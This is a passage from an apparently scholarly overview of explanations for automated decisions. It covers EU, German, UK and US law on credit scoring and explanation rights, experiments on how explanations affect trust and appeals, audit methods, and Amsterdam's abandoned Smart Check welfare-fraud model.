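- Disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender's training process could have produced 100 such models, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If approval is the right answer given the applicant's data, 70 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant. (That is the risk before anyone knows which model the lender got. It doesn't mean that a particular refusal has a 30 percent chance of being wrong.)

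### Letting people test the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model several times with changes they choose themselves. Behm could have asked about the personality test and then about his race, and the employer could not have steered him towards a harmless answer. Queries need a limit, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. People may also not know what to ask. Behm knew about his disorder but may not have realized that it mattered to the test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help, much as a doctor asks a patient with a headache about possible causes the patient wouldn't have thought of.

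In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) suggests giving people 30 days after a decision to request access to the version of the model that made it, and then allowing them up to 50 queries. In Stewart's example, Maria is 58 and gets a hiring score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. She wouldn't automatically win her case, but the employer would have to justify the difference. Fifty queries would be enough to test every combination of changes to five yes/no characteristics (31 queries) but not six (63). Companies might also make the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

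Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. The people or agencies challenging the decision succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had some evidence of how the system behaved, and in one of the 11 where they had none. In four of those 11 cases they had a detailed explanation, and they lost all four.

This is weak evidence that access helps challengers win. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and that challengers with strong cases may be more likely to get access. One person did all the coding, and the totals differ slightly between tables. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so "access" partly measures how strong the case already was.

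### Is there a right to an explanation?

Query systems and case workers cost money, and institutions may ask why they should pay for them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave an influential answer in 2022. As Huang and Grote describe it, she bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, which includes being able to pursue your goals within society's rules and to contest decisions made about you. An applicant who doesn't know why a lender refused them can't tell whether to save more, apply elsewhere or complain. This argument applies even when the refusal was correct, because the applicant still has to decide what to do next.

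Grote and Paulo objected in 2025 that people need both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret explanations correctly, and that we can't expect laypeople to have both. If they are right, institutions would have to produce explanations that were of little use to most people. Grote and Paulo would prefer independent bodies to check that models are safe, as happens with medicines. Other critics argue that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions, and Karlan and Kugelberg reject the right altogether.

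Counterfactuals are a partial answer, since children learn to think about how the past could have gone differently sometime between the ages of five and twelve. But people can understand a counterfactual without knowing what to do with it, as Yaojun's case shows. The objection is convincing against explanations that people have to use on their own, but much less so when a case worker helps them. Most defendants can't interpret a statute either, so they have lawyers to help them use their right to appeal. Independent testing is valuable, but it can't replace explanations, because a model can pass every test and still be given a false record of a default for one applicant.

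### Feeling fairly treated

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On seven-point scales, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

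People's intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. On average, people given either explanation still leaned towards appealing. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling respected.

A larger experiment, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), shows how much the content of an explanation matters. In it, 4,250 people in Germany read letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Each letter came from either an official or an automated system, and gave one of four kinds of reason or none. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason.

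| Reason in the letter | Official decided | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the decision | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Why this person got this decision | +0.82 | +1.22 |

People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones, a gap that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) also report for court rulings in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. Case-specific reasons reduced the gap from about half a point or more to about 0.2 points.

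Saying that a decision followed the "applicable regulations" gives the recipient no information, since every official decision is supposed to follow them. Yet this empty reason improved ratings nearly half as much as the real one when an official had decided, and about a quarter as much when the decision was automated. In the university case, when an official had decided, people rated the empty reason about as highly as reasons specific to the applicant.

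Even the specific reasons contained little that anyone could check. The mother learns from the daycare letter that the centres she chose have no free places, but she can't tell whether someone with a weaker claim got one.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for people to claim Social Security. After each practice question, some participants got a useful explanation, some got one with no new information, and some got none. Those who got useful explanations did better on a later test of understanding than those who got empty ones, but both groups were equally satisfied. The participants were learning a task rather than receiving a decision about themselves.

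Empty explanations may be less persuasive when people know they come from a machine. Shymanski and colleagues describe two studies. In one, empty explanations increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. In the other, they made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Henning and Langenbach did find an effect for automated decisions, though it was small compared with the effect of real reasons.

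### Is it good if fewer people appeal?

Appeals take time and money, and unfounded ones delay other appeals. Henning and Langenbach also cite research that found people are more likely to obey the law and cooperate when they think procedures are fair. But some rulings are wrong, and an appeal may be the only way to correct them.

Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and people appeal 40 percent of the wrong rulings and 40 percent of the correct ones. The table compares two ways that explanations could reduce appeals.

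| | Wrong rulings appealed (of 100) | Correct rulings appealed (of 900) | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Explanations reassure everyone equally | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Explanations help people recognize mistakes | 60 | 180 | 240 |

Appeals fall in both cases. If explanations reassure everyone equally, ten more wrong rulings go unchallenged. If they help people recognize mistakes, people challenge 20 more wrong rulings, even though total appeals fall further. The Dublin results show that people were less inclined to appeal, but not whether the explanations helped them tell wrong rulings from correct ones. The effect of empty reasons in the German experiment is a good reason to worry that some of the reduction comes from reassurance alone.

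Institutions that judge explanations by satisfaction or the number of complaints may choose less useful ones. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kizilcec on an automated grading system. Explaining the grading procedure tended to increase trust, but adding details of the calculation reduced it, even though a student would need those details to find a mistake in their grade.

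A court could check whether its explanations discourage people from appealing wrong rulings by having judges review a random sample of the rulings that nobody appealed. If the share of wrong rulings in that sample rises after the court introduces explanations, while its rulings overall are no less accurate, the explanations are probably discouraging those appeals.

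## What does the law require to be explained?

People who want to challenge a decision sometimes have a legal right to an explanation. In the EU, someone refused a loan by a computer can demand to know which of their data it used and how. American lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer was involved. These laws don't prescribe a technique such as SHAP or counterfactual search, so each lender has to work out whether its software produces the kind of explanation the law requires.

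| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Automated processing alone makes a decision with serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, and a review |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Someone bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
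| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The principal reasons |

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

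Article 22 excludes many decisions because it covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. EU data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision outside the article. An officer who approves whatever the system proposes doesn't meet that standard, but one who considers each case does, even if they rarely notice a mistake. The used-car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment were free to override the AI and still followed most of its wrong advice. A borrower could lose the right to an explanation because of a human check that didn't help them.

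Credit agencies used to have another way to avoid the duty to explain. They could say that they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), the court ruled that calculating a score is already an automated decision if the agency's customers rely significantly on it. The duty to explain therefore also applies to the company that has the model.

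*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions about drivers. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected signs of possible fraud, and permanently deactivated some drivers with persistently low ratings. The authority found that Uber broke the rules both by making these decisions automatically and by failing to tell drivers about them. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved in these decisions.

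Hennis recommends that a human reviewer see why the system flagged a particular person, not only that a score crossed a threshold. That is sensible, but the experiments on reliance suggest that seeing the reasons won't be enough to make reviewers catch errors.

### What counts as meaningful information?

In the leading case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, states that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court adds that it may be appropriate to say how far different data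 would have changed the result.

A lender that used the loan model with three yes/no inputs could do all this in one short letter. The lender would tell our applicant that everyone starts with 30 points, that a stable income added 30, that a recent default took off 20, and that having both a stable income and a long residence added 10. The total was 50, and the lender requires 65. Without the default, the total would have been 70.

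SHAP fits this standard less well because its numbers for our applicant depend on a reference that played no part in the lender's decision. A careful lender would at least have to state the reference and explain what the numbers mean. LIME is even harder to defend, because it describes a second model that the lender never used. The Court did not say whether an approximation can be good enough, so a lender takes a legal risk by using a black box instead of a readable model.

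The counterfactual that the Court suggests is faithful, but it covers only part of what the customer is entitled to know. The Court also wants the explanation to help people challenge the decision, and counterfactuals often don't. The bank that overstated an applicant's debts told them only about their income. For this applicant, the most valuable part of the Court's standard is a plain list of the data used, which requires no explanation method and would have shown them the wrong figure.

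The Court ruled that a company that objects to giving an explanation because it would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A national law can't exclude the right to an explanation in every case that involves a trade secret. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

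The conflict with secrecy is greatest for readable models. The letter to our applicant reveals nearly all of the lender's formula, while a few attributions from a neural network reveal very little about the network. So a company that wants to protect its model has a reason to prefer one that is harder to explain.

### The German judgments on SCHUFA

The 2023 ruling left national courts to decide, case by case, whether a score had played a determining role. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the later German decisions as divided. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, answered some of the open questions in four cases.

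Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one case. In 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had given its customers about him over the previous year and a risk rating for each type of data. SCHUFA had given the same bank probabilities from 2.13 to 22.43 percent that he would meet his obligations, and the letter did not explain why they varied. He asked how SCHUFA had calculated the scores, and the appeal court in Dresden ordered it to disclose more, including how it weighted the data.

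SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). The Federal Court set aside the Dresden judgments insofar as they went against SCHUFA, and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. But the court's reasoning is much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result, as Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports:

- If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other.
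- SCHUFA can't refuse by claiming in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm.
- The right may not cover the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.
- The claimants have to rewrite two parts of their requests, which were too vague.

*SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) says that the letters from 2023 don't satisfy the right where it applies. The Dresden court must decide how much detail SCHUFA has to give.

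The Federal Court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. At first, a claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company turned them down soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, meaning that the company would have accepted the claimant with a better one. The company could test this counterfactual by changing the score and rerunning its decision process, which the claimant can't do.

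Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can learn how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. The objection is persuasive. People can ask to see their stored data in advance, which may be enough to find a false entry, but they won't learn from it how much harm the entry could do or whether correcting it is urgent.

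An agency with a complicated model could explain its weights by type of data using grouped attributions, like the "stability" factor that combined income and residence in the loan model. But grouping can hide which entry within a type led to the unfavorable result.

The unexplained range from 2.13 to 22.43 percent needs a different comparison. SCHUFA could use the data behind one score as the reference for the other, so that the attributions add up to the difference between them. This would work only if the same formula produced both scores. SCHUFA calculates scores for specific purposes, so the formula may have changed rather than the man's data, in which case the explanation should state that the formula changed.

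A year earlier, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden had already required an individual explanation. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a lender rejected a person's application after they received a score of 85.96 percent. The court found that SCHUFA should have explained the specific factors and their weights. A score of 86 percent sounds good to anyone who doesn't know how other people score, so the explanation also needs to cover what the number means.

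### New credit rules since November 2026

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, so having a loan officer make the decision no longer removes the duty to explain. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and can ask for a review. Member states must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, as a summary by Austria's parliament confirms.

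The lender now has to explain the whole assessment, which may combine several models. Suppose a bank feeds a credit agency's score into its own model. An attribution might show that the agency's score lowered the applicant's result in the bank's model by 20 points. That explanation would be faithful to the bank's model, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the agency's score was low. The bank can't give a full explanation unless the agency explains its score.

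Germany's new scoring rule, § 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on the same day. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by a committee of the German parliament, contains the text. It lets credit agencies and other companies use scores in automated decisions about contracts, on certain conditions. When someone asks, whoever calculated the score must tell them:

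- which of their data and which criteria went into it
- the relative weights of the categories and individual criteria that influence it most
- what the particular score means
- the scores it calculated, and who received them.

The company has to keep this information for a year. This is useful because lenders retrain their models, and an explanation from this year's model may be wrong about last year's decision. The person can also contest the decision and have a human make it instead.

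"Weights" have an obvious meaning in a points system but not in other models. In the loan model, a long residence is worth 5 points on average, but that figure is wrong for every applicant, because the real effect is either 10 points or nothing. The text of § 37a doesn't specify whether a company may report averages. The judgment in C-203/22 points towards individual weights, because it concerns how the company used the particular person's data.

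§ 37a also bans certain inputs, including age, sex, names, address data, and payments into and out of bank accounts. If "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address, the lender would have to drop that input from its model. This would remove the proxy for birthplace that the explanations did not reveal, though other inputs may still act as proxies.

Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a decision by Germany's data protection authorities, stresses that § 37a is only an exception to the ban in Article 22. Companies that use scoring still need a separate legal basis for processing the data.

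SCHUFA has since replaced its scoring method. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, dates the change to 17 March 2026 and notes that SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people. The new score has twelve published criteria, which should make it much easier to explain. However, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), is about complaints that the new score is still hard to follow.

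### The AI Act and the role of the system

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in the procedure. As with the Consumer Credit Directive, the right applies even if a human made the final decision.

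No explanation method calculates the system's role in a decision. SHAP can divide the score among the model's inputs, but it can't show whether the loan officer looked at the score before or after forming an opinion, or how often that officer overrides it. The lender would need a record of what the officer saw and did. Without one, it could be unable to comply even if its model is readable.

It is less clear when people will be able to use this right. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so organisations may argue that it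 has no effect before December 2027. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may rarely apply in consumer credit.

### Britain allows what the EU restricts

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since reversed the default in Article 22. Rijo explains in the overview of automated decisions that, since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK version have allowed significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards include giving people information about the decision and letting them respond, contest it and get a human involved.

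An EU applicant can sometimes argue that the lender had no right to automate the decision. A British applicant will usually have to argue that a safeguard was missing or inadequate, so more depends on whether the information they got was good enough. Germany's § 37a brings credit scoring there somewhat closer to the British approach, but it defines the required information much more precisely.

### American lenders must give their reasons

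In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a consumer credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This duty applies however much of the decision was automated. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark is not enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness.

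The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that lenders must not pick a reason from the standard form if it isn't their real reason. These circulars are guidance. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain if the Bureau withdrew them.

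An American notice can still contain much less than a European explanation. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it lets lenders write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender doesn't have to say how much each reason counted or what would have changed the decision.

A ranked list of attributions fits this format well, since the lender needs only the names of the top few factors. But the commentary's two example methods use different comparison groups, and the choice between them can change which names come out on top. Take the bank that subtracts twice an applicant's debts from their income, and the applicant whose file shows an income of $45,000 and debts of $10,000. With these invented averages, the two comparisons give opposite reasons:

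| Compared with | Average income | Average debts | Effect of applicant's income | Effect of applicant's debts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at or just above the pass mark | $60,000 | $15,000 | −15 | +10 | Income |
| All applicants | $40,000 | $5,000 | +5 | −10 | Debts |

Both reasons are faithful to the model, and the bank could defend either. But this applicant really owes only $5,000, and only the second notice would give them a reason to check what the bank had recorded.

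## How do auditors and ethics reviewers use explanations?

The bank in that example could give one applicant either of two opposite reasons, and a regulator couldn't judge from either one whether the bank should be using its formula at all. To judge that, reviewers have to examine the whole system and everyone it scores. Explanations can help them find inputs worth testing, but most of their evidence comes from records of decisions and outcomes, and from the people who work with the system or are affected by its results.

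### What a reviewer has to establish

| Question | Main evidence | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: should anyone automate this decision? | The aim, the alternatives, the views of people affected | Nothing |
| Target: does the model predict what matters? | Who labelled the past cases, and how | Occasionally a hint, if a strange input ranks high |
| Data: do past cases resemble future ones? | A comparison of the training data with current cases | Signs that the model relies on a quirk of the data |
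| Errors: who bears them? | Error rates for each group | Which inputs produce a gap |
| Human oversight: do staff catch mistakes? | Records of what staff saw and when they overrode it | Something for staff to check, if they can |
| Appeal: can people get mistakes corrected? | The number of appeals and their results | Grounds for some appeals |

An explanation is based on the purpose and target already chosen for the model, so it won't reveal that a hospital is predicting the cost of care when it should predict patients' need for it. A reviewer finds that mistake by asking what the numbers in the training data stood for. Reviewers also can't assume that staff who see a heat map will catch the model's errors, because many people in the experiments on reliance did not.

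Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Protiviti, are more hopeful in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*. They think internal auditors can use explanations to check transparency, human oversight and fairness. But they say "it depends" whether adding explanations to a system helps it comply with the AI Act, because some methods oversimplify the model or give inconsistent results.

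### One review from start to finish

Suppose a regulator reviews the lender whose model uses stable income, recent default and length of residence.

The regulator starts with the documentation. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and other researchers, most of them at Google, proposed a standard form for it called the *model card*, a few pages describing what a model is and is not for, what data the developers used, and how well it works for different groups. The lender's card shows that the lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, so nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

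The regulator then looks at the group statistics, which show the 40-point gap in approval rates between creditworthy native-born applicants and creditworthy immigrants. If the lender never asked where applicants were born, the regulator has to get that information first.

Model-wide explanations can then show the source of the gap, here residence alone. If the model were a black box, the regulator could also average the size of each input's SHAP values over many applicants to see which inputs matter most.

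Damen and colleagues trained a black-box model on public loan records with nine inputs, including age and sex. The model gave one applicant an 82 percent chance of being a bad risk, and the explanation method LIME identified a low checking account balance and young age as the main reasons. That is a good reason to test how the model uses age.

A reviewer should look at the paper's table of results before its LIME chart. As labelled, the table shows that 165 of the 200 test loans were good, so approving every loan would have been right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the model. The rows and columns are probably swapped, because 30 percent of the loans in the full dataset are bad. In that case, approving every loan would have been right 70.5 percent of the time. The model is therefore at best 3.5 percentage points more accurate than approving every loan, and an explanation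 of one applicant's score wouldn't show that.

The regulator then tests the suspicious input directly. When it changes "short residence" to "long residence" for the creditworthy applicants whom the lender refused, the model approves all of them. This proves that the model uses length of residence. To judge whether the lender has a good reason to use it, the regulator also needs to know whether people with a short residence repay less often. The lender doesn't know, because it doesn't lend to them, but it could find out by approving a random sample of them and tracking whether they repay.

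If the people in the sample repay as reliably as everyone else, the lender should drop residence from the model, which closes the gap without losing accuracy. If they repay less reliably, the regulator has to make a value judgment about whether the extra accuracy justifies the gap. If the lender refuses to run the trial, the regulator has no evidence that the lender needs to use residence, and has a good case for stopping the system.

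### A flaw that good test results hid

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their saliency maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that hospital staff add to mark the patient's left or right side. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so anything that differed between the collections helped predict the diagnosis.

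The networks did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals, so an ordinary accuracy test there could also have exposed the problem. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may also work in a new hospital, in which case the test would miss it. A reviewer who suspects that a network relies on the letters can cover them, or paste them onto other X-rays, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Explanations worked well here because anyone can see that a letter in the corner is not a symptom. But length of residence looks like a sensible thing for a lender to consider, so a reviewer could see it at the top of a chart and not question it.

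### Impact assessments

A model card describes a model, but the same model can do much more harm in one setting than in another. Article 27 of the AI Act therefore requires some organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before using a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risks for certain kinds of insurance. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. Organisations will have to fill in a standard questionnaire, send the results to a national authority, and update the answers when something changes. The Commission is taking comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027.

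Organisations carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessments. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, notes that they face few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against treating the assessment as a checklist. A regulator who receives an assessment would do well to test its claims.

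The Commission's research department has also published a method for EU-funded research projects, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). It includes one questionnaire for researchers and another for the ethics experts who review their proposals. Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but the document is advice and not official EU guidance.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be, and how hard it would be to put right. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero said that a similar model has four levels because people tend to choose the middle one when there are three or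 five.

The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights. This is sensible because an average would let good data security make up for discrimination. But two assessors can easily disagree about whether a risk is "medium" or "high", and Mantelero accepts that the result depends on the expert's skill and judgment. A reviewer can reduce this problem by asking for the evidence behind each rating. For discrimination, that should include error rates by group.

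Simple models need this scrutiny too. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants a broad legal definition of AI because less complex systems can also contain biases and lead to discrimination.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of them, and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

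The city chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM) so that staff and applicants could see why the model flagged someone. An EBM is readable because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The city's model used 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

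This difference makes the scores misleading. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance that a case was worth investigating in the training data, where half the cases were. If only 7 percent of real applicants are worth investigating, and nothing else differs, the same score means a chance of about 9 percent. A reviewer could have spotted this problem from the documentation, before looking at any curves.

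The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. The table shows four measures for its original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the second measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and by the other three it was harder on non-Dutch applicants. The city decided to equalize the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others were worth investigating. Even if the third measure were equal, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would therefore be about 31 percent more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who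 had done nothing wrong. They make up a smaller share of their group, so the same proportion of mistakes would fall on fewer people.

The city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

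To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among everyone else, it did the reverse. This weakens the link between nationality and the label, so proxies for nationality become less useful for predicting the label. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongly flagged people. But the gap in the second measure grew, and so did the one between full-time parents and people without children, a gap the city hadn't checked.

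The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a panel that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 the council asked for the experiment to end. It wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

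In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. (Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced them, so it is unclear how direct the comparison with caseworkers was.)

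Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. An unbiased model would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about one in 25. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which fairly describes what a pilot of this size could show. He and others wanted about another year of testing.

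In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured bias in their work and had not corrected it.

### What transparency did for Amsterdam

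The city disclosed the model's inputs, so the Participation Council could object to particular ones and get them removed. The city also disclosed the model itself, which let journalists invent an applicant and see what score the model would give. The journalists confirmed the city's findings and discovered the problem for parents.

But the city found the bias by counting wrongly flagged people, which would have worked just as well with a black box. Reading the model also didn't reveal why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because the threshold was too low, but found the change in bias harder to explain. The pilot used the corrected model, so likely explanations include different applicants, different judgments by investigators, and chance, none of which would show up in the model's curves.

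Public documentation can also go out of date. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the government Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes two claims that the pilot did not support: that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assesses applications better than staff do.

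### What outside reviewers can see

| Access | What a reviewer can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, outcomes and group membership | Error rates by group, as ProPublica found for COMPAS | Which inputs cause a gap |
| Permission to query the model | Which changes to an application alter the result | How often the model is wrong about real people |
| The model's full formula | How it treats every input, if people can read it | How often it is wrong about real people |
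| The model and individual records | All of the above, including for combinations of groups | Whether the past cases had the right labels |

Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals for eight characteristics, such as gender and Dutch citizenship. Lighthouse Reports thinks this could become a template for audits that respect privacy.

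The arrangement has two weaknesses. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and some differed from its earlier report by more than rounding could explain, although the journalists saw no sign of manipulation. They also had separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants, which can't show how the model treats non-Dutch women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality might leave this kind of bias in place. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) report that journalists were able to test Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model on anonymised data about residents. Even anonymised individual records let a reviewer check any combination of the characteristics they include.

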